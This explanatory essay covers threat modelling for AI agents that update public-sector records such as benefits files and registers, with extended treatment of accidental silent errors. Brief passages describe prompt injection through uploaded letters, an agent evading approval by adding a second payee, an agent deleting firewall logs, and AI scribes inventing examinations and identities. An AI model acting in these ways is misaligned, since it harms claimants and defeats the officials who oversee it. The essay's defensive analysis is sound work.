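# Threat modelling for AI agents that act on public-sector records

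## What are public record systems, and what can AI agents do in them?

A public record system is the database or file that a public body treats as the authoritative account of a person, case, property or event. Examples include birth registers, benefits files, land registers and criminal records. Officials have long used conventional software to help keep these records, and that software follows rules a programmer wrote in advance. A few governments now connect AI agents to these systems as well. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by using tools and can change things outside the conversation. A language model learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language, so an agent can handle a letter or a photographed contract whose form no programmer foresaw, but it can also misread the document and act on the mistake.

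Threat modelling is a practice from computer security for thinking through such failures before they happen. A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation must protect, what could go wrong, how it could happen, how bad it would be, and what the organisation does about it. In a public record system, the most important thing to protect is the correctness of the records, because people's income, legal status, property and liberty depend on them.

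### What makes a record authoritative

A civil register records births, marriages, deaths and, in many countries, home addresses. A school, bank or pension office that needs someone's address or marital status asks for an extract and acts on it without repeating the registrar's enquiries. Some entries also have legal effect. Once a registrar records a death, the pension stops and the heirs can claim. If the registrar records it against the wrong person, much of this still happens until somebody corrects the entry.

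A benefits file is a looser collection of applications, pay slips, caseworkers' notes and calculations, but rules still govern it. Michigan's official manuals prescribe what a case record must contain and which data exchanges feed it, according to the state's auditor general (Ringler, 2026). One computer system, Bridges, handles eligibility for Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes), food assistance and other benefits, so a single wrong field can affect several programmes at once. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a disabled woman whose Medicaid application Michigan denied after she lost private insurance. The attorney who helped her overturn the denial attributed it to an IT error. Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials of disabled people,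 and the state said it knew of no systemic problem. Bridges is conventional software, and no AI agent was involved. But a person harmed by an agent's error in such a file would be in the same position as Noon, who could not apply to a competing Medicaid office and needed a lawyer to get the decision changed.

Criminal records affect people mostly when others, such as employers, licensing bodies and border officials, consult them. UA.News' *In Ukraine, it is now possible to order a criminal record certificate* explains that Ukraine issues certificates for work or study abroad with an apostille, a stamp that makes them valid in other countries that have joined the relevant Hague Convention. A mistaken entry can therefore reach foreign officials who cannot see the underlying file or correct the mistake.

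Many people learn of a mistake in their records only when they are refused something, and even then an explanation may be hard to get. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked. Public bodies can also keep making the same error without the warning a bank gets when it mixes up accounts and loses customers, because people cannot switch to another register of births.

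### What an agent is made of

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber-security agencies, lists the parts of an AI agent. An agent has a model, which interprets the situation and chooses actions; tools, the software it acts through; outside data sources; a memory; and permissions, which determine what its tools may access. To see how these parts work together, suppose a woman who receives housing benefit moves to a new flat and uploads a form and a photograph of her tenancy agreement to the council's website.

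1. The upload starts the agent. Ordinary software gathers what the model will read: the council's standing instructions, the form, and the text of the tenancy agreement.
2. The model produces a plan, which might be to identify the person, check the new address, update the file and send a confirmation. A rule-based program would process the fields on the form and either ignore or reject a handwritten note that her son is staying at the old flat. The model can take the note into account, rightly or wrongly.
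3. The model calls a search tool. It outputs a structured request with a name and date of birth, and other software runs that request against the benefits system. Two people match. The model has to pick one, look for more evidence or hand the case to an official.
4. The agent consults its data sources, here a postal address list and the council's manual on proof of residence. The tenancy agreement also gives a new rent and names a second tenant, and both could change the amount of benefit.
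5. Memory supplies notes from earlier steps or earlier contacts, for instance that she phoned about the move last week.
6. The model composes a write, which is any action that creates, changes, merges or deletes a record. In this case it is a command to replace one address with another from a given date. Permissions determine whether the benefits system accepts it. An account with read access gets an error message. An account with access to the address field succeeds, and an account with access to the whole file could change her bank details too.
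7. The benefits system stores the address and adds a line to the audit trail, the protected log of who or what changed a record, when, on what authority and from what evidence. Data exchanges pass the new address to other programmes, and the next letter goes there.

The model never accesses the database directly. It produces text, and the software around it treats some of that text as commands. The same model could be used in an output-only system, which produces text for a person and changes nothing itself. Government Executive (2026) describes a food-assistance pilot of this type, in which a caseworker asks how a change in income would affect a client and receives an answer with cited sources. The caseworker gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility". That tool differs from the council's agent mostly in its permissions and its connections to other software, so a public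 body can turn one into the other without buying a new model.

### Five levels of action

An outsider therefore learns very little about a public body's exposure from knowing that it "uses AI", and would learn more by asking how much the system may do before a person steps in.

| Level | What the system does | In the change-of-address case |
|---|---|---|
| Read and flag | Reads records and points staff to a possible problem | Reports that the address on a pay slip differs from the one on file |
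| Draft | Prepares an entry or letter that an official can use, edit or discard | Fills in the update form and leaves it unsent |
| Write after approval | Makes a change once a person has approved it | Shows the old and new address, then updates the file when an official accepts |
| Write alone | Makes a change that nobody approves individually | Updates the file; staff see the change later, if at all |
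| Issue a formal decision | Performs an act with legal effect, such as granting a benefit, refusing a permit or raising a debt | Recalculates housing benefit at the new rent and sends notice of a lower award |

The levels describe tasks rather than products, so one agent may change addresses on its own but only draft decisions about money. A task at one level can also have effects at another. If payment software recalculates an award whenever the address changes, an agent with permission to change addresses is in practice deciding awards, regardless of its specification.

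Michigan's review of cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food-assistance scheme, shows how much can depend on even the lowest level. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state senate subcommittee in March 2026 about an AI tool that reads cases before payment goes out. He said the department had done 17,500 such case reads in three months. The tool combines AI with rules-based indicators. A department spokesperson told States Newsroom (*Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026) that it flags discrepancies and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. It runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform that hosts both language models and other kinds of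 machine learning, so we can't tell from the platform alone whether a language model reads the cases.

How well the tool works is unclear. Knezek credited it with catching more than $150,000 of potential payment errors. Michigan Public reports that this total came from about 1,500 case reads, or about $100 a read, while Newsweek's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that it came from all 17,500, or less than $9 a read. The total counts potential errors that the tool flagged, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

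A false flag does not change a record, but it can delay a payment or lead a caseworker to look for reasons to refuse it. Michigan has a financial motive to look for such reasons, because a 2025 federal law will eventually require states with payment error rates above 6 per cent to bear up to 15 per cent of benefit costs, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10 per cent. States Newsroom, citing a Brookings Institution analysis, notes that wrongly rejecting an eligible applicant does not count towards that rate. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, has asked the department for its records on the tool. Its attorney Phil Mayer told Michigan Public that he wanted evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from second-language speakers.

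Knezek also mentioned a simpler tool that scans pay stubs and enters the figures, which staff can verify afterwards. This kind of character recognition is years old and would not usually be called an agent, but it puts data into the file, unlike the AI case reader as the department describes it.

### Which public bodies run agents on records in 2026

Most government use of language models remains well below the write levels. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 64 per cent of OECD member countries use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) for at least one purpose in government. This use is concentrated in lower-risk work. Of 36 countries, 20 use it to support public servants with tasks such as drafting and search, and 15 use it to produce reports or summaries. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, before most agent launches, and does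 not include the United States or Germany. The evidence on government use of agents consists of a few official statements, many of them promotional.

Ukraine's Diia.AI is the best-documented working system. It is an assistant in the state's online portal and mobile app, and it uses Google's Gemini model. In May 2026, *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) announced that people could get residency certificates for themselves and their children by asking in the app's chat. They could already get income certificates on the portal. The service was then in public beta. By August it had served more than 6.5 million users, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ в "Дії" зможе сам платити штрафи*, based on an interview with Roman Kyslyi, a Ukrainian government AI official. Kyslyi's September column for Channel 24, *Від цифрової до агентивної держави*, adds that the assistant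 can help users with their own credit histories.

These functions fit the five levels awkwardly. The agent obtains an official document on which others will rely, and according to the ministry's description, no official reviews it. But a certificate restates what the register already contains without changing it. The app also offered residency certificates through its menus before the agent arrived, so the model probably selects an existing service and conventional software produces the document. If so, the model's mistakes would mostly be requests for the wrong thing. For traffic fines, the agent checks for a debt and the user makes the payment. Automatic payment of small fines, perhaps up to 200 hryvnias, is planned. Kyslyi maintains that the final signature or confirmation stays with the citizen. This is a kind of approval, though a citizen can check her own name and address more easily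 than how an office will apply the law to them.

The United Arab Emirates goes further, at least for licences. In July 2026 the emirate of Ajman used an AI agent to renew a trade licence, the country's first government transaction of this kind according to Middle East AI News' *Ajman launches trade licence renewal AI agent*. The state news agency WAM reports in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) that the agent notifies a business before its licence expires, coordinates with the municipality if the lease also needs renewal, and then completes the licence renewal. A renewed licence has legal effect, so if no official approves each renewal, the agent issues formal decisions, though routine and usually welcome ones. WAM mentions human oversight "where required", which leaves unclear whether an official approves each renewal.

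Other Emirati claims are harder to classify. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement calls its AutoGov feature the world's first "AI public servant" and says it renews licences automatically. Either a language model or a scheduled rule could do that, and it is unclear from the description which one does. Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 services as "AI-enhanced, autonomous", but 13 of them rely on a payment reconciliation framework, and rule-based software has matched payments to accounts for decades. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the federal government's first four agents, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support, mainly assist staff. That would put most of their work at the read-and-flag or draft level. Mira, a planned "concierge agent" for all federal services, has been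 approved and is due to start in March 2027, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

In the United States, announcements of AI agents in government are well ahead of their use. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) reports that Google launched a preview of an agent product for government in October 2026 and named the federal health department and the state of Missouri among its early users. Google advertises the product for uses that include processing pay stubs and leases submitted by the public. Two weeks later, Amy Gleason, a senior official at the department's Medicare and Medicaid agency, said that employees at the agency and the department had language models in their browsers but lacked agent capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted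 Government Services*. The two statements are compatible if "early user" means a small trial. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an official quoted in GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* described claims automation as compiling information for the people who decide claims. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reported in January 2026 that Britain's planned GOV.UK assistant would begin with careers guidance for jobseekers, an output-only task.

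Gleason's own experience suggests that AI agents can act on a public body's records even if the body has not deployed any. She set a personal AI agent to recover wrongly withheld taxes from the District of Columbia. The agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up by phone. An outside agent like this one is run by someone other than the public body and reaches the body's systems through public websites, forms or interfaces.

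The six cyber-security agencies behind the Australian guidance advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most benefits files and criminal records. The Emirati government decides service by service where to use agents. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said officials had mapped all government services and found that the risk of a mistake exceeded their tolerance in about 30 per cent of them, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. Both approaches require a way to judge the consequences of a mistake.

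### The four questions of threat modelling

Adam Shostack, a security engineer, popularised a version of threat modelling based on four questions. It starts with "what are we working on?" and "what can go wrong?", then asks how the team will deal with those problems and whether its work was good enough.

To answer "what are we working on" for its address agent, the council needs to draw the seven steps above with every connection between them, and write down the level of action for each task and the offices that rely on the file. A vague answer makes the rest of the threat model unreliable. For example, a council that describes its project as "an assistant for address changes" has overlooked the rent figure in the same file, which determines a payment.

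"What can go wrong" covers accidents as well as attacks. The model may choose the wrong one of two people with the same name, or read flat 12 as flat 21. Someone may use a forged tenancy agreement to redirect another person's post. An official who approves two hundred changes a day may stop reading them. The harm depends on the record as much as on the error. A wrong address in a library's database means someone misses a reminder, but in a benefits file it can mean that a notice with an appeal deadline goes to an empty flat.

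The council then matches measures to failures. A letter to the old address would expose both the forged agreement and the confusion of namesakes, because in each case someone would learn of a move she never made. It would do little about the misread flat number, because the tenant expects a letter about her move and may no longer be at the old address to see the mistake. To catch that mistake, the council needs to compare the record with the original document or allow the agent to enter only addresses on the postal list. The postal list helps only if the building has no flat 21.

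To find out whether all this was good enough, somebody has to test the agent before launch and afterwards compare a sample of its writes with the evidence. Few governments require this of any AI system, let alone agents. In the OECD's survey of 36 countries, 14 required risk assessments before deployment, 11 conducted audits afterwards, and 10 reported measuring what their AI systems had achieved.

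## What changes in a threat model when the AI can act?

Suppose a woman who receives housing benefit posts the council a letter with her new bank account number, and a language model misreads one digit. In an output-only system such as a chatbot, a caseworker asks the model for the number and types the wrong one into the file, unless she checks the letter and notices the error. An agent calls the update tool itself and enters the wrong number within seconds. A threat model for the chatbot can deal mostly with what people read and believe, but one for the agent must also cover the next payment run and every office that receives a copy of the number.

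### One wrong account number

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, describes this as a move from "conversational" to "executive" systems, where a failure can make a change that nobody can reverse instead of just producing incorrect text. The caseworker had a chance to catch the mistake, although a busy one might copy a number without looking. The agent removes that chance unless the council adds another check.

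The agent also writes with the council's authority. Payment software uses whatever number the file contains, without the scrutiny a person can give a chatbot's answer. The audit trail will look normal whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker used its identity, because in both cases an authorised account changed a field that it had permission to change. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that attackers who act under a trusted agent's identity leave logs that appear legitimate.

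If an agent enters a wrong account number in a housing file, the error remains after the caseworker closes the chat window, unlike a wrong answer that she didn't use. Every monthly payment then bounces or goes to a stranger until somebody corrects the number. An overnight data exchange may also copy the wrong number to the office that pays council tax refunds. A caseworker who later corrects the housing file can easily miss the copy, and if the exchange runs in both directions, the copy may overwrite her correction.

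An agent can also repeat the same fault very quickly. Suppose a bank redesigns its letters and prints a customer reference where the account number used to be. A clerk who got several of these would probably ask a colleague about them, but an agent could work through the whole week's letters before the office opens. Rule-based software repeats its faults too, but it would often reject a customer reference where it expected eight digits. A language model is more likely to find something plausible in the letter and carry on.

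AI agents still carry the risks that chatbots already had. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks the main ones for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 list begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system too much power to act. Excessive agency was sixth on the 2025 list. Misinformation is still on the list, and it belongs there because a claimant who gets the wrong appeal deadline from a chatbot can lose her appeal even though no record has changed. An agent that writes letters can make the same mistake, so the council has to consider the old threats as well as the new ones.

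### How many records are wrong at one time

Because an agent's mistakes stay in the files, they accumulate. The standing wrong records are those present in a system at one time, made but not yet corrected, and a short formula gives their average number:

N = V × p × (1 − d) × T

N is the number of wrong records not yet corrected, V is the number of writes per day, and p is the share of writes that are wrong. d is the share of those wrong writes that checks catch before the system commits them. T is the mean number of days until somebody corrects a wrong record that the checks missed.

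In a hypothetical council, an agent makes 5,000 writes a day and gets 0.5 per cent of them, or 25, wrong. Checks catch 60 per cent of these errors and miss the other 10. If errors take 90 days on average to correct, 900 records are wrong on a typical day. The agent makes 450,000 writes in 90 days, so the council could truthfully report that about 99.8 per cent of committed changes were correct even with 900 records wrong.

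The formula applies Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. Under this law, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. The errors need not be independent or evenly spaced, but the rates must hold steady for much longer than T, and a new agent has not been running that long. It starts with no wrong records and adds ten a day, so after a month there are at most about 300, and a review then will make the agent look much safer than it is.

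The formula also assumes that somebody eventually corrects every wrong record. If one in ten of those that get through is never corrected, T is not finite for the whole group, and 365 permanently wrong records accumulate each year in addition to those awaiting correction. The formula counts only one wrong record per wrong write. If data exchanges copy each wrong number to three other systems and the copies last as long as the original, the 900 wrong records become 3,600.

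Halving the error rate halves N, but so does raising the share caught from 60 to 80 per cent, or cutting the time to correction from 90 days to 45. A council that cannot improve the model it bought can still catch more errors or correct them sooner. The formula applies to clerks as well. An agent that took over their 5,000 writes at half their error rate would halve N if d and T stayed the same, but they may not, since the clerk who used to notice odd letters has gone. V may also rise, because an automated write takes so little effort that officials find more things to update.

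The formula can mislead when errors come in rare bulk events. Suppose that once in 1,000 days the agent misapplies an instruction and overwrites 20,000 account numbers in a night, and the repairs take 90 days on average. Over many years, this adds an average of 20 wrong writes a day, which raises the average number of standing wrong records by 1,800, to 2,700. But the actual number is around 900 on most days and around 20,900 on the morning after the event. A council that estimates p from a few ordinary months will have no data on such an event. Bulk events therefore need a separate entry in the threat model, and probably a cap on how many records the agent can change in an hour. The formula also gives a mistyped phone number the same weight as a stopped benefit, so it cannot rank failures by severity.

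### What the established methods find

Shostack's question "what can go wrong?" is hard to answer from scratch. Security engineers have several methods to help them think of possible answers, and most of these methods assume an attacker.

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is named after six kinds of threat. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, lists them as spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws how data moves through the system and considers all six at each trust boundary, a point where information or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part. The council's mailroom scanner is one such point. Somebody could send a forged letter in the claimant's name (spoofing) or alter the scan on its way to the agent (tampering). If the log does not show which letter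 justified a change, someone who later denies having sent it may be hard to contradict (repudiation). A letter might also contain text that induces the agent to change fields the sender has no permission to change (elevation of privilege).

The council should look for these threats, but the misread digit is not one of them. The claimant is who she says she is, nobody altered her letter, the agent had permission to update the field, and the log is complete.

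Researchers have extended STRIDE for AI, mostly by adding attacks. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) argues that traditional threat modelling targets deterministic flaws, which produce the same failure under the same conditions, and is poorly suited to models that fail some of the time. It widens tampering to include contaminating training data, and elevation of privilege to include jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to bypass its restrictions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to AI agents. According to *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), STRIDE and the OWASP lists both fail to follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. It instead uses MAESTRO, which examines an agent's architecture layer by layer.

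OWASP's agent lists are better than STRIDE at directing attention to an agent's components. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats, among them false entries in an agent's memory, misuse of its tools and forged messages between agents. It defines threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", and most entries involve an attacker, though a few do not require one. The entry on misaligned behaviour covers agents that adopt harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". One of the document's examples of "cascading hallucination attacks" also has no attacker. In it, an agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents act on its conclusion.

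A shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, followed in December 2025. In *Agentic Security*, his slides on the list, Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates tool misuse with an agent that accepts the instruction "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input leads it to treat valid records as old and delete them, and every step stays within its permissions. In a benefits office, a well-meaning manager could cause the same deletion with a vague instruction. So the list can help an office think about accidents if its readers are willing to consider how each entry could happen without an attacker. Even then, they would find little about an agent that simply misreads a letter.

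MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents. MITRE (2026) has since used the catalogue to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to identify "chokepoint" techniques on which adversaries rely. A council could test its letter-reading agent against such techniques before launch. ATLAS's coverage of agents is still incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes it as focused on the vulnerabilities of language models, and *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the American government from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, asks MITRE to expand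 it. Even a fuller catalogue would not cover errors such as the misread digit, because ATLAS lists what adversaries do.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, which usually deals with accidents, and is used in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work out which system states (hazards) could lead to them. They then identify the unsafe control actions that would produce those hazards and write constraints to rule those actions out. Harm can arise even when every component works "as designed".

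For the benefits agent, one loss is that the claimant goes without her rent money. The hazard is a file containing a payable account that is not hers, or no working account at all. The control action is "update the account number", and STPA distinguishes four ways in which it can be unsafe:

- The agent fails to make a necessary update. The claimant has closed her old account, her letter sits in a queue, and the payment bounces.
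- The agent makes an update that causes the hazard. It enters a wrong digit, or enters the right number in a namesake's file.
- The update comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, for example after the payment run has started.
- The agent stops too soon or goes on too long. It changes the housing benefit file but not the linked payment, or keeps using a temporary account after the end date in her letter.

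The misread digit falls under the second of these, and the analysts don't have to decide which part was at fault. They can write a constraint, for example that the council must not pay into a new account until the bank confirms the holder's name. This would work against a forged letter as well as a misread one.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such an analysis into rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and gives the reason in an email to colleagues. No attacker is involved. The researchers list everyone the agent affects, identify what each of them values, and turn these values into potential losses. They then derive rules from the losses, for instance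 that private details must not reach the email tool and that every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. Software outside the model checks every tool call against the rules, so enforcement does not depend on the model remembering them.

A benefits office could copy the second rule almost word for word and require a letter to the claimant after every change of account. The evidence that this works is still thin. Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length for violations. Without the rules, it quickly found private data leaking into an email; with them, it found no violation. But they tested only a formal model of a calendar agent and had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a working one. Such rules also govern where data may go and in what order tools may run, so they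 can ensure that the letter is sent but not that the new account number is correct.

STPA has two other drawbacks. It gives no probabilities, so the council cannot use it to estimate whether to expect one misread digit a day or one a year. It also takes a lot of work, which makes it tempting to let AI do some of it. *ASTRIDE* already uses AI models to produce threat analyses directly from system diagrams. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identified hazards including an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. A council that uses AI to draft its threat model therefore has a second AI system to check.

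### The five risk categories of the May 2026 guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical case.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In one example, a procurement agent can reach financial systems, email and contracts, so an attacker who takes over one minor tool can change contracts and approve payments. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the agent. A support agent might check its permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the stored answer, even after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

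Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in unexpected ways, either on its own or because somebody manipulates it. For example, an insider might ask a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. A small planning flaw can overload a group of agents, one of which then makes something up that the rest accept as true. Accountability risks concern whether anyone can find out afterwards what happened. If several agents together approve payments or update records and an error appears, the logs may be too fragmented to show which step caused it.

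An attacker or malicious insider drives the first three cases and may play a part in the fourth. The accountability case is the only one about updating records, and it needs no attacker. The misread digit also falls under this category, in the part headed "accuracy", where the agencies note that language models "quite often make mistakes" and fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible answers. This is an odd place for it, because accountability concerns who can explain an error, while the claimant mainly needs someone to prevent or correct it. Still, a council that works through all five categories will come across ordinary error. The guidance doesn't estimate how often such errors occur, though, and the council would need that estimate for the formula.

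### Seven threats of delegated action

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, June 2026) presents a threat model for agents that modify systems of record. The model covers companies, but its seven threats carry over easily to a benefits office.

| Threat | What it could look like in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Text in an uploaded letter changes what the agent plans to do |
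| Tool chain abuse | The agent may read medical evidence and may email landlords, but it does one after the other and reveals a diagnosis |
| Connector overreach | The agent needs one letter and gets access to the whole mailbox |
| Approval evasion | An official must approve any change of bank account, so the agent adds a second payee instead |
| Delegation chain exploitation | A caseworker's agent hands a task to another agent, which uses powers the caseworker lacks |
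| Audit opacity | Nobody can reconstruct which document led to a change |
| Workflow integrity loss | Changes that are each permitted add up to a process nobody authorised, such as closing cases before the appeal period ends |

Tallam mainly argues that existing permission software cannot deal with these threats. Such software checks one request at a time and allows or denies it. It doesn't track the agent's whole plan or what the agent did earlier, such as reading a confidential file. When one agent delegates to another, the software usually checks only the last agent in the chain, and it has no natural way to express that a delegate should have less power than the agent that delegated to it. Tallam proposes a control layer that adds these missing capabilities and can also pause an action, narrow it, refer it to a person or roll it back. In tests of the layer's core, the limits on delegated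 power held in every trial, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. The full system has not yet been tested with a live agent.

The paper explicitly excludes what it calls model behaviour, including whether the model is accurate. Tallam gives the example of an inaccurate summary, which counts as a model-quality problem that the control layer does not address.

This is a reasonable limit for control software, because a permission system cannot determine which digit the claimant wrote. The control layer would still help somewhat with honest mistakes. It would block those that break a rule, and its evidence records would make the others easier to trace.

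However, the exclusion does not work as the boundary of a public body's whole threat model. When the agent misreads the account number, none of the seven threats is present. The agent has the right permissions, it carries out the task the council gave it, and the log is in order, yet the claimant's rent money goes to somebody else. Summaries and actions are also hard to separate in an agent, because a summary is often the step before a write. If the agent reads a monthly rent of £590 as £950 and then recalculates the award, the misreading is out of scope, and although the write is in scope, the control layer allows it because the agent has permission to recalculate awards.

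Ge, too, considers only attackers, and proposes that a second model judge whether each tool call fits the agent's task. In Ge's tests, five such judges caught 93.0 to 98.5 per cent of the malicious calls that came from injected text or poisoned reference data. But an update with one wrong digit still fits the task "update the claimant's bank account", and a judge that sees only the task and the proposed call cannot check the number against the claimant's letter. The judges also block legitimate calls. Ge calculates that if 1 per cent of calls were attacks, only 22.7 per cent of the calls blocked by the best locally run judge would be attacks. In a benefits office, most of the other blocked calls would be for ordinary claims.

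FDD asserts that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do. This is a possible defence of the exclusion, but FDD gives no count of failures to support it. And an agent whose job is to update account numbers needs the authority to update them, so better permissions would not have saved the claimant's rent. FDD's more useful suggestion is to begin with outcomes that must never happen and engineer them out, whatever the cause. This is the logic of Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, and like STPA it applies to accidents as well as attacks.

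### A new discipline or ordinary security?

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance says organisations should handle agent security within their existing cyber-security frameworks. The agencies reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT, and established measures such as access control, monitoring and incident response still apply.

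Others think agents have fundamentally changed security. "Once AI began taking actions, the nature of security changed forever," wrote Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) when they announced the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. In 2026, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, asked for comments on the security of agents. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) and another research body replied jointly that existing frameworks "were not defined for such adaptive, autonomous agency" and are not mature enough to cope with it. Another response, *Agent Security RFI*, argues that agents are different because they select their own actions, so an organisation has to trust their judgment as well as their execution.

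The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common position in the responses, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend the existing NIST frameworks rather than create a parallel one. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose novel threats and that basic cyber security principles remain relevant but need adapting. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and some of them have a commercial interest. Large cloud companies have already built their products around the existing frameworks, while firms like Zenity sell protection designed specifically for agents.

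Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much adaptation is needed. FDD rejects the idea of a new "security philosophy" but lists assumptions in NIST's standards that no longer hold. One is that an organisation can attribute each action to a particular actor, which becomes difficult when agents create further agents. Tallam holds that early computer security principles, such as least privilege (giving a user or program only the access its present task needs), carry over unchanged and that only the software enforcing them has to be new.

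The agencies seem right that, in a public body, the people who manage accounts, logs and backups should do the work. These people already control most of what limits an agent, and a separate AI security team would have to go through them anyway. But ordinary security practice may not be enough. In the same guidance, the agencies say that analysing individual components is insufficient for agents, and they recommend STPA, a method from outside the security field.

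Neither camp says much about plain inaccuracy, since security specialists mostly ask who could misuse a system and what access they would need. An agent that gets 0.5 per cent of its writes wrong without anyone misusing it poses a problem closer to one that benefits offices have long handled by checking a sample of cases against the evidence. If the council leaves the threat model to its security team, the staff who do those checks may never see it.

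## How do an agent's ordinary mistakes damage records?

An agent can damage a benefits file by making a silent error, which is a wrong write that looks valid and raises no alarm. This can happen without an attacker, a broken rule or a software crash. Most record systems have one automatic defence against bad entries, a format check, which tests whether an entry has the right type, length and range, and whether compulsory fields are filled in. It rejects 31 February as a date of birth, but it accepts another person's date of birth because that is a real date.

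### Six kinds of silent error

| Error | Example in a benefits file | Does a format check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread document | A tenancy starts on 1 July and the agent enters 7 July | Only if the misreading produces an impossible value |
| Invented value | The form omits a child's date of birth and the agent supplies a likely one | No |
| Omitted entry | A letter reports a new job and a new baby, and the agent records only the job | Only if the field is compulsory |
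| Wrong person | The correct new address goes into a namesake's file | No |
| Merged people | The agent combines the files of twin sisters with the same initial | Rarely |
| Old value over newer one | A caseworker corrects the rent while the agent is working, and the agent then saves the old figure | No |

Format checks work best against misreadings. Some reference numbers include a check digit, which software calculates from the other digits, so one misread digit usually makes the number invalid. But US Social Security numbers, rents and dates have no check digit.

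A format check may even encourage an agent to invent a value, because leaving a compulsory field blank produces an error message and a plausible guess clears it. The best evidence of invention comes from AI scribes, output-only systems that draft a clinical note from a consultation for a clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes without giving the scribes any patient records. Some of the 565 notes contained invented patient identities and dates. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. One of these notes had an examination section describing the patient's rash, although the clinician had said during the call that an examination was impossible.

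Fox and colleagues had two AI models try to refute each suspected error, with a third to break ties, and at least one error survived in 31.3 per cent of the notes. The figure was 24.8 per cent without invented identities and dates, since a connected record system would often supply the real ones. In a sample of the notes, between 28 and 97 per cent failed, depending on how strict the reviewer was. An independent clinician upheld all 12 of the errors in a separate check, so the errors seem real even if the rate is uncertain. A scribe's note at least goes to somebody who took part in the consultation, but nobody comparable reads a benefits file that an agent fills in alone.

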